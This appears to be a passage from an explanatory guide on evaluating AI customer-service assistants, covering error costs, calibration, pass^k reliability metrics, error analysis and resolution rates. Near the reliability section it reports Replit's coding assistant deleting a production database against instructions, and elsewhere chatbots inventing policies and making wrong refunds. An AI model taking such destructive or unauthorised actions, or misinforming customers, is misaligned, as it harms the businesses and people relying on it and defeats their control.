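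In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the idea that customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

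Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, so the case shows what a wrong answer can cost but not how often language models give one. The reply also wasn't strictly a false acceptance, because the airline had a policy on the matter and the chatbot should have stated it. But a customer who relies on a returns policy that the shop's assistant invented for partner sellers could make much the same complaint.

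The award leaves out most of what the mistake cost the airline. Its staff exchanged emails with Moffatt over several months and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and an employee then had to defend the claim. The decision came 15 months after the chat. Any other customers who had received the same reply could also have brought claims. The case also brought bad publicity. Business Law Today's note on it cites a *Washington Post* story with a headline about the airline having to honour its chatbot's promise.

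Regulators can add far larger sums to the cost of a mistake. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the affected customers.

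But most customers who receive a wrong answer never go to a tribunal. If one false acceptance in 100 cost C$812 and the rest cost nothing, the average cost would be about C$8. The formula uses this average, so a team has to estimate both how often a mistake leads to a dispute and what the dispute costs.

Gupta cites an industry average of US$17.19 for an IT support ticket handled by phone in North America. If each false refusal costs the shop one such call, the switching point of 45 corresponds to a cost of about US$774 per false acceptance. Air Canada's payment was worth about US$600 at the time, so System B would remain cheaper than A even if every false acceptance led to a payment of that size. Only indirect losses could make A cheaper.

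### Guessed costs

Few teams could say with confidence whether a false acceptance costs 20 or 60 times as much as a false refusal, and in the example the choice of system depends on it. The formula can make a guess look precise. A team that wants to launch can also abuse it by lowering the assumed cost until its system passes.

Fixed limits also rely on a guess about the costs. A team that adopts a 5% limit has accepted some ratio between the two costs without seeing it, and writing the ratio down makes it easier to challenge. To prevent abuse, the team should agree on the costs before it sees any results, as it should with targets.

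A rough range for the cost of a mistake is often enough. The shop doesn't need to know the exact cost of a false acceptance if everyone agrees that it is below 45. Gupta tested how much the cost estimates mattered by repeating the ticket experiment with 16 combinations of costs, from 0.5 to 2 for using a person and from 2 to 20 for a wrong queue. In 14 of them, the policy chosen in advance cost less than both routing everything and routing nothing. But the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.22 to 0.88, so the right threshold depended heavily on the costs.

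Lei and colleagues ran a similar check on a test of 20 language models in which each question has its own cost of error. The ranking hardly changed as they raised the cost of a needless refusal from 0.5 to 4, but it began to change noticeably at 8. Including costs at all made a big difference. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers to answerable questions but came 14th on the cost-weighted score, partly because it answered many questions it should have declined.

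*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) defines the price of an error as the amount the organisation using the system would pay to avoid one, and prices a refusal in the same way. The shop's managers could improve their guesses by asking what they would pay to prevent one invented returns policy, and what they would pay to save one customer a needless phone call.

People who struggle to put a sum of money on each mistake can compare mistakes instead. Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time, asked them to pick the questions where a failure would do the most and the least harm, and turned the choices into a scale of harm. They then collected the same judgements from 25 people for 1,500 of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is enough to separate serious mistakes from trivial ones, but it wouldn't settle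 whether one mistake is 40 or 50 times as bad as another.

Estimates are most useful for frequent, moderate losses, such as phone calls and return postage, because the shop can check them against its own accounts. They are least useful for rare disasters, because the shop has no accounts to check them against and a small change in the assumed probability can outweigh every other term in the formula. A hard gate of the kind IMDA recommends is easier to defend for rare disasters.

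### Unreliable confidence

The threshold rule needs the probability that an answer is right, and a language model may not give a usable estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of success accurately. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how errors would count. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher.

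Smaller models can be worse at following a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models responded to the wording and barely to the number. A shop that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into its assistant's instructions may get more refusals, but they may not reflect a 90% threshold.

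This objection applies to the threshold rule but not to the expected-cost formula. To compare systems A and B, the shop only has to count their mistakes on a test set and multiply by the costs. The calculation doesn't use either system's confidence, so it works even if they don't report any.

A team that does want a threshold can set it by experiment, outside the model. In Gupta's main test, a threshold of 0.60 on the classifier's score gave the lowest cost, although the costs implied a threshold probability of 80%. Tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 went to the right queue about 85% of the time, and those between 0.50 and 0.60 about 73% of the time, so a score of roughly 0.60 corresponded to an 80% chance of correct routing. Reading the score as a probability and setting the threshold at 0.80 would have raised the cost from 0.472 to 0.556.

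This works only if the confidence score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When Gupta asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, to sort tickets after seeing a few examples, it reported 100% confidence in every answer and was right on 45.9%. Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match the success rate observed on other tickets, changed every score to 48%. That was about right on average but useless for deciding which tickets to hand to a person. With an 80% threshold, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt that Gupta tried sent every ticket to a person, so the method failed safely but automated nothing. The models had seen at most a few examples per queue and no definitions, so these results are weak evidence of what a well-prepared assistant could do.

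Recalibrated scores can also fail on unfamiliar requests. Moon applied a threshold to these scores outside the models, so raising it could never produce more answers. When Moon recalibrated on the same kind of questions as the test, at a threshold of 50% this clearly beat instructing the models to answer or abstain, but the advantage at 75% was uncertain. When Moon recalibrated on one collection of trivia questions and tested on another, the external threshold did worse than the instruction at 75%. The shop would need to set its threshold on its own customers' requests and check it again when those requests change.

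## The case for measuring repeated success and the severity of failures

The expected-cost formula uses error rates, which are averages. An assistant that always fails on the same few requests can have the same error rate as one that fails at random across all of them. Reliability engineers, who study how complex systems such as aircraft and power stations fail, treat these two cases as very different. They want to know whether a success will repeat on the next attempt, whether anyone can predict which attempts will fail, and how much damage a failure does.

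In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that fits both. The statement "the assistant is 90% reliable" includes none of these. Their definition of failure covers how a system reached its result as well as the result itself, so a correct refund would count as a failure if the shop's assistant skipped a required identity check. They also count declining or escalating as reliable behaviour when the system detects that it lacks support for an answer. The evidence is no longer valid once the model, documents or tools change.

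### Three ways to count success

pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. A customer of the shop usually gets one attempt. For the shop, pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same request all get what they need.

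*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a customer-service test, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools and a policy to follow. The agent succeeds if the end state passes a check. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. GPT-4o is now old, but the metric is still used, for example in *T1-Bench* (2026).

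To estimate pass^k, a team runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The team then averages it over the tasks. Suppose the shop's assistant handles a refund request correctly in nine runs out of ten. For k = 2, the estimate is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%. For k = 8, it is 9 ÷ 45, or 20%.

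Raising the observed success rate to the power k is a simpler way to estimate pass^k, but the result is too high on average. For k = 8, an observed rate of 90% gives an estimate of 43%. If the true success rate is 90%, the true pass^8 is also 43%, but over many sets of ten runs this shortcut averages 55%, while the formula averages 43%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the corresponding problem with pass@k, which the shortcut underestimates.

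The formulas with p also assume that attempts are independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested this assumption on longer tasks and found systematic violations, so counting repeated successes is safer than inferring them from a single-run score.

### Two systems that both complete 90%

Suppose the shop is choosing between two assistants, Erratic and Steady. Erratic has a 90% chance of success each time it attempts any task. Steady always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

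| | Erratic | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row is a score for how often repeated runs of a task have the same result:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the assistant always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Each of Erratic's tasks scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. Steady's tasks all score 1, including the one it always fails.

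The repeat consistency rate requires every run of a task to agree, so it falls as the number of runs increases. Erratic would score 82% with two runs of each task and 43% with eight. The outcome consistency score depends less on the number of runs, but it is too high when there are few. With five runs per task, Erratic would average 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an assistant with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

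Both assistants fail the same number of customers, so if every failure costs the same, the expected-cost formula doesn't distinguish them. But Steady's failures are easier for the shop to work around. If the task Steady always fails is refunding an order split over two cards, the shop can send those requests to staff and let the assistant handle everything else. No such rule would help with Erratic, because any request might fail. Erratic's failures are also harder to find, since a tester who tries each task once will see nine in ten succeed.

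### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess reliability. They identified four common concerns and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The (2p − 1)² score |
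| | Choice of actions | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the time, cost and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail ÷ normal success |
| | Environment | Success after changes to data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal success |
| | Rewording | Success on reworded requests ÷ normal success |
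| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it did |

They applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

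The agents attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword each task five times, using typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In separate runs, they injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, as a model judge, then checked the record of the task for broken rules and errors and graded their severity.

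Where possible, they used the setting that makes a model's output least random. They acknowledge that this may overstate the reliability of agents that perform best with more randomness.

### What the 15 models did

The project's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, shows scores averaged over the two benchmarks. In late November 2026 it still covered the same 15 models. It has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or newer models such as Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8, so it doesn't measure how reliable the best current models are.

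Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An early version of the research reported a lower range, 30% to 75%, using a formula that gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task with four successes in five runs. The older range still appears in *New Paper* by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, an essay that accompanied the early version. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

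Rewording requests caused more trouble than technical faults. Most agents recovered well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some did much worse when a request was phrased differently. In Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, the rewording scores range from 1.00 down to 0.66, so one agent lost about a third of its successes. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request does less damage when only a few actions are possible, whereas on GAIA it can start an agent on the wrong web search and affect every later step. The shop's assistant is closer to the airline case, but the shop would still need to test it with its own customers' phrasing.

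The dimensions can also combine, as when a customer types carelessly while the order system is slow. Aayush Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025) therefore tests repeated runs, altered requests and tool faults together. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests were reworded and included irrelevant details or mid-task corrections. The test used only 20 tasks with two runs per configuration, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

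Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not consistently better at identifying which attempts have failed. The most accurate agent on the dashboard completed 80.0% of tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, the ability to tell its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is chance. If the shop had this agent hand over the requests it was least confident about, the selection would be little better than random. On GAIA, the least accurate agent scored much higher for discrimination than the most accurate one, with 0.73 against 0.57.

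Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Across the 15 agents, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. This comparison exaggerates the lag because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was already 0.84 or higher for every agent and had little room to rise. The results for outcome consistency and discrimination are better evidence of slow progress.

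### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that have the same accuracy score because each completes 80% of its tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and has overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

Their safety score accounts for how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the result is:

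safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a grave one 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts, so many minor violations can't outweigh a grave one.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Suppose the shop's assistant does something disastrous in 1% of conversations and nothing wrong in the rest, giving it a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those disasters would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a slight improvement in consistency would offset the drop. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint, much like IMDA's hard gates.

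But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An assistant that commits a minor violation, weighted 0.25, in 4% of conversations scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation, weighted 1, in 1% of them. The shop should therefore report the number of grave violations separately. Aviation regulators similarly set the strictest limits for the worst failures, with a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

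Newer models broke fewer rules. Compliance ranged from 0.67 for the least accurate agent to 0.99 for the most accurate. In the airline tasks, the most common violations were financial errors, such as wrong charges and refunds. These are also among the worst mistakes a shop's assistant could make.

Rabanser and colleagues report that most violations were of low to moderate severity, but the scale is lenient. A language model judged severity from 0 to 10, using instructions that described 6 to 8 as high and gave exposure of personal data as an example. The scoring treated ratings from just above 5.5 to 8 as medium, with half the maximum weight. A shop that considers a leak of customers' addresses serious should set its own weights. It should also check the grades by hand, since the model can make mistakes.

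The paper opens with real incidents, including one in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues say their metrics could have revealed the weakness before release. That is plausible, but they inferred it from accounts of the incidents and didn't test the systems involved.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

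A system needs to be more reliable if nobody checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for a tool that helps a person, but not for a system that acts alone. They point out that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because programmers review the suggestions. A customer-service chatbot usually has no reviewer, so its errors reach the customer.

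If the shop's assistant has a 90% completion rate and drafts replies for staff to approve, and staff catch nine out of ten bad drafts, 1% of customers receive a bad reply. If the same assistant answers customers and pays refunds by itself, 10% do. The shop could therefore accept a 90% completion rate for drafting but not for letting the assistant act alone.

This argument depends on people checking carefully. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the human causes of failure. An assistant that is usually right gives staff little reason to stay alert. If its failures are unpredictable, they have to read every draft with equal care, whereas with Steady they could concentrate on split-card refunds.

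A second AI system is not an equivalent safeguard, because Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together. If an assistant and its checker each missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would get past both, but shared failures could make the real figure much higher.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a supervised pilot to live use, but they don't propose figures. Their approach is compatible with fixed targets and mainly adds more measures that need them.

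### If models become accurate enough

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that never failed would not need a separate measure of reliability, since it would be perfectly consistent and could always be fully confident. But they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Erratic and Steady do.

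In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, reliability would stop being a separate concern once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their results would put reliability at 100% within three years, but they reject it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Their experiments can't confirm that forecast.

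The four most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the four highest overall reliability scores, which gives the objection some support. Part of this link arises because the overall score measures predictability by the Brier score, which equals accuracy for an agent that always reports 100% confidence. But accuracy does not explain all of an agent's reliability, as the most accurate agent's discrimination score shows.

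For an ordinary shop, the bar could be lower than 99.9%. An assistant that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would have a pass^8 of 92%, and its failures might be tolerable if they were cheap to fix. The shop would still need to know whether any failures involved large sums.

### When variety is useful

Variation is sometimes useful. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless, and an agent that can reach a result in several ways may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that teams can give less weight to any metric that doesn't suit their application, or leave it out.

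This objection has little force for the shop. Outcome consistency compares only successes and failures, so the assistant loses points if it approves a refund on Monday and refuses the same refund on Tuesday, but not if it words its replies differently or looks up records in a different order. The shop might still want to measure the order of actions if it has to audit them.

### Whether pass^k is unfair on hard tasks

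pass^k falls when tasks are harder as well as when an assistant is erratic. Suppose an assistant always solves half of a difficult test set and never solves the rest. Its pass^8 is 50%, only slightly above Erratic's 43%, although its results never vary.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the τ-bench tests for Southeast Asian languages, addresses this by dividing pass^k by pass@1. With k = 3, the assistant that always solves the same half of its tasks scores 1, and Erratic scores 0.729 ÷ 0.9 = 0.81. The ratio removes the effect of tasks that an assistant never solves, but it still depends on how difficult the other tasks are. An assistant with a 50% chance of solving each task scores only 0.25.

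An agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so the score is misleading by itself. In the GAIA results, one agent answered 79.2% of questions correctly and another 12.9%, yet both scored 0.84 for consistency. The shop should report this score only alongside the task completion rate.

Another response is to give partial credit. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. They divided each task into weighted steps. For one bug fix, finding the cause was worth 0.25, an effective repair 0.35, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests 0.20 each. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so length alone didn't determine how badly the agents failed.

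Khanal and colleagues also found that the stronger models' success rates varied much more across long tasks than across short ones. They interpret this as a sign of ability, which makes sense because a model that fails every long task shows no variation.

Partial credit makes sense only if a partly completed task has some value. A programmer can build on a correct diagnosis of a bug. But if the shop's assistant cancels an order and then fails to issue the refund, the customer may be worse off than if it had done nothing.

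## The case for reviewing failures and measuring results in use

A team is unlikely to test whether its assistant cancels an order without issuing the refund unless somebody has seen it happen. Many people who build assistants therefore read conversations before choosing what to measure. Among them are Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught a course on evaluating AI products to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Their rule in *AI Evals*, a guide based on their students' questions, is to write tests for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine".

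They reason that a language model can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to predict. They are especially critical of ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, which may have little to do with a particular application. An estate agent's assistant could score well on both while offering viewings of homes that aren't available to view. Task completion is a more useful measure, but it only shows how many requests failed, and the shop has to know what went wrong to fix them.

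### From conversations to tests

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a cycle of collecting conversations, writing notes on them, sorting the notes and repeating. The shop would collect about 100 varied conversations, with the full record of messages, look-ups and changes to orders. Before launch it has no real conversations, so it can invent requests. To stop these from sounding alike, Husain and Shankar suggest listing how customers differ, such as by mood and type of request, and writing 20 combinations by hand. A language model can then add more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each one into a message. The shop can use invented requests to find failures, but not to measure how common they are.

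Next, one person who knows the customers well, perhaps the shop's head of customer service, reads the conversations and notes whatever went wrong. If a conversation went wrong in several ways, the first problem is the most important to record because it may have caused the others. The notes should also cover faults outside the language model, such as an order tool that can't supply a tracking link. Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed marking scheme first, because readers checking a list tend to overlook problems that aren't on it.

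The reader then groups similar notes and counts them. For the shop, the result might look like this:

| What went wrong | Conversations out of 100 | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Said the parcel was on its way but gave no tracking link | 12 | Adds the link to the order tool |
| Quoted the 30-day rule for opened headphones | 8 | Rewrites the instructions, then tests similar questions |
| Asked for an order number the customer had already given | 6 | Corrects the instructions |
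| Cancelled an order without refunding it | 4 | Repairs the process and adds an end-state check |

The missing refunds are the rarest of these failures but probably the most urgent, because customers are owed money. The tracking link needs a repair but no new metric. Husain and Shankar reserve labour-intensive automated tests for failures that persist after the obvious repairs. A program can easily check whether a refund exists, but a model judge makes errors, so Husain and Shankar recommend having an expert label 100 to 200 examples of each failure to develop and check the judge.

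The cycle continues until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, advised reading at least 100 conversations. They now suggest reading 30 unaided and then letting an AI agent search the rest for similar failures, with a person accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that updates the categories as the person works and chooses which conversations to show next. The person reads alone first because the agent's early guesses could influence what they notice.

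Error analysis and evaluation took up 60% to 80% of development time in Husain and Shankar's own projects. Their advice, which they call "sharp opinions", rests on experience, and they sell a course in it. But the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It calls error analysis essential and credits close reading of outputs, alongside metrics, with driving improvements. During a web pilot, the GOV.UK Chat team noticed that some people got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, so the team let the assistant ask clarifying questions.

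Reading a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find rare failures. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of conversations, and a 90% chance of missing one that affects 0.1%. Husain and Shankar suggest searching for warning signs, such as unusually long conversations or repeated attempts. That finds more failures, but the shop still needs a separate random sample to estimate failure rates, because the search picks conversations that are likely to contain failures.

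### Why 70% can be better than 100%

Husain and Shankar warn that a team whose system passes every test probably isn't challenging it enough. They add that a 70% pass rate "might indicate a more meaningful evaluation". This doesn't necessarily conflict with a 90% target, because a score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the assistant.

Suppose the shop's assistant completes 98% of routine requests and 50% of difficult ones. It scores 93% on a test set that is nine-tenths routine and 74% on one that is half routine. It would therefore meet a 90% target on the first test set but not the second, even though customers get the same service.

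Failure review makes this problem worse because it keeps adding difficult cases. Say the assistant passes 184 of 200 cases, or 92%. The shop then reads more conversations and adds 40 cases based on the failures it finds. The assistant passes ten of these, so its score falls to 81%. A manager who has to keep the score above 90% has a good reason to stop looking for failures.

The shop can avoid this by keeping two test sets. One should match the mix of requests customers send, and the 90% target should apply to it. The other should contain difficult cases the team is working on. Anthropic makes a related distinction between tests of what an agent can't yet do well, which should start with a low pass rate, and tests of what it could already do, which it should pass almost every time. A 70% score on the second kind would be alarming. For ordinary delivery questions, it would mean that three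 in ten of the customers asking them didn't get the help they needed.

Once an agent reliably passes a difficult test, Anthropic advises moving it into the set of tests used to catch regressions and running it continuously. Husain and Shankar would run a test less often, or retire it, if it always passes. In most cases, the choice probably depends on cost. The check for missing refunds is cheap enough to run before every release, even if it hasn't failed for a year, but a test that needs a model judge and regular human labelling is harder to justify.

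For teams that want a single number, Husain suggests a "pass all" rate, which counts a conversation as a success only if it passes every check. This rate also depends on how many checks the test includes. An assistant that passes each of ten unrelated checks 97% of the time would pass all ten in only 74% of conversations, and an eleventh check would lower the figure further. Husain suggests calculating separate rates for checks that should block a release and for faults the team can tolerate.

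Husain and Shankar expect people's standards to change as they read, which seems to conflict with IMDA's advice against changing them. A manager might approve of sending all large refunds to staff, then reconsider after reading how much the wait annoys customers. The shop can follow both by revising its standards during development and settling them before the test that decides the release.

### What customers do next

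Since test sets change, a score from this year may not be comparable with last year's. For tracking progress over longer periods, Husain and Shankar recommend also using product metrics, such as revenue or the number of customers who leave. A support team has some more direct measures:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Conversations that end without a request for more help | Customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer |
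| Handover rate | Conversations passed to staff | Whether staff needed to take over |
| Repeat contact | Customers who return with the same problem | Customers who go to another shop |
| Complaints | Customers who report a bad experience | Customers who don't bother |

The shop can count all of these without knowing the correct answer to each question, but it needs to look at several together. If the assistant invents a returns policy for a partner seller's lamp, the customer may thank it and leave, and the conversation will look successful until the parcel comes back a week later.

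A controlled comparison, or A/B test, makes such measures much more informative. The shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version of its assistant and compares the results. Without random assignment, a new version introduced in January could look worse because people were returning Christmas presents. Suppose each version serves 5,000 customers, and the new one raises the resolution rate from 70% to 75% but also raises repeat contacts from 10% to 12%. The new version looks better on resolution rate alone, but the extra repeat contacts suggest that some customers left with answers that didn't work. Anthropic notes that these comparisons can take days or weeks, need enough traffic, and don't show much about why a result changed unless the team also reads the conversations.

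### Fin's resolution rate

Fin is a customer-service agent from Intercom, a software company that later renamed itself after the product. Intercom reported in March 2026 that Fin resolved an average of 67% of conversations across more than 7,000 customer teams. Salesforce (2026) reported an average of 76% when it completed its purchase of the company in September.

In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher defines two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed if the customer says that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, and assumed if the customer leaves after the answer without asking for more help. The headline average combines the two, although a confirmed resolution is better evidence of success than an assumed one.

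Intercom counts an assumed resolution when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. It deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. In this rule, Intercom doesn't mention customers who phone instead. It doesn't count a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied. However, if a business has set Fin to collect information before a handover, Intercom still counts a resolution when a customer asks for a person and then stops replying.

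By this definition, the shop's polite non-answer about the parcel would count as a success if the customer gave up. The Air Canada chatbot's advice to Jake Moffatt, who left the chat and bought two tickets, would also count. The resolution rate measures how much work the agent keeps away from staff, which is useful for planning staff numbers, but it is a weaker measure of whether customers got what they needed.

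One customer's recount illustrates the gap. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) described 40 conversations from the previous four weeks. Intercom's system had marked 16 of them resolved, a rate of 40%. The customer judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of those 16, which leaves seven real resolutions and a rate of 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, an arithmetical error). This was one unhappy customer's judgement of a small number of conversations with an older version of Fin, so it can't correct the 76% average. Any business can repeat the exercise. If the shop's software reported a 76% resolution rate and staff found that 15 of 100 randomly chosen conversations marked resolved had solved nothing, the corrected rate would be about 65%.

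Fin also uses that level in its guarantee, offering to pay $1 million if a customer in its Guarantee Success Program doesn't reach a 65% resolution rate. Eligible businesses must have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, and run Fin on Intercom's or Zendesk's help-desk software. Faughnan, in *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, adds that the rate covers live chat and email, and that the company's own studies found a 65% rate for human agents.

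These were the terms in July 2026, before Salesforce completed the purchase. A separate offer refunds up to $1 million of fees to new customers who are dissatisfied within 90 days. The legal terms in Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) cover only this refund, which the company can withdraw at any time. They don't mention the 65% pledge or how long a customer must stay below 65% to receive the money.

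The pledge sets a fixed target and a substantial penalty for missing it. At the list price of $0.99 per resolution, a business with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so the penalty equals roughly six months of fees. But the 65% target is 11 points below the reported average, the company being tested wrote the definition of success, and the pledge does not protect businesses against wrong answers.

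On 12 March 2026, Intercom also changed its billing to charge for "outcomes", which include handovers to staff at a point the business chose in advance. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin hands over because it couldn't answer or because the customer asked for a person. The resolution rate still excludes handovers, so a business may now pay for outcomes that don't raise that rate. The change makes sense for tasks that need a person. If the shop has decided that staff should handle every refund split over two cards, the assistant should collect the details and pass them on.

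### How other teams evaluate their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in live use or a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no test set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own test sets, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

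In the survey, 74% of respondents with deployed agents used human checking, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. They could choose more than one method, and only 31 people answered the question. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some of the results.

The interviews suggest that many teams skip test sets because they are hard to build. Some teams had spent months collecting and labelling data in regulated fields, and one supplier customised its agent so heavily for each client that a standard test was impractical. Feedback from use can also be slow. A team working on insurance approvals learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients' care.

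These findings describe what teams do but don't establish that it works better than testing against targets. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Just over half of the deployed agents in the survey mainly served the organisation's own employees. Unlike most of a shop's customers, employees can often spot a mistake and are close to someone who can fix it.

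### Results from GOV.UK Chat

The GOV.UK Chat team has published more about its assistant's results than most teams have. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* covers two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The assistant's accuracy score rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90%, and the assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer. That would miss Rotascale's 90% completion target, but the accuracy standard is strict, and many of the answers that assessors marked inaccurate were right about part of the question.

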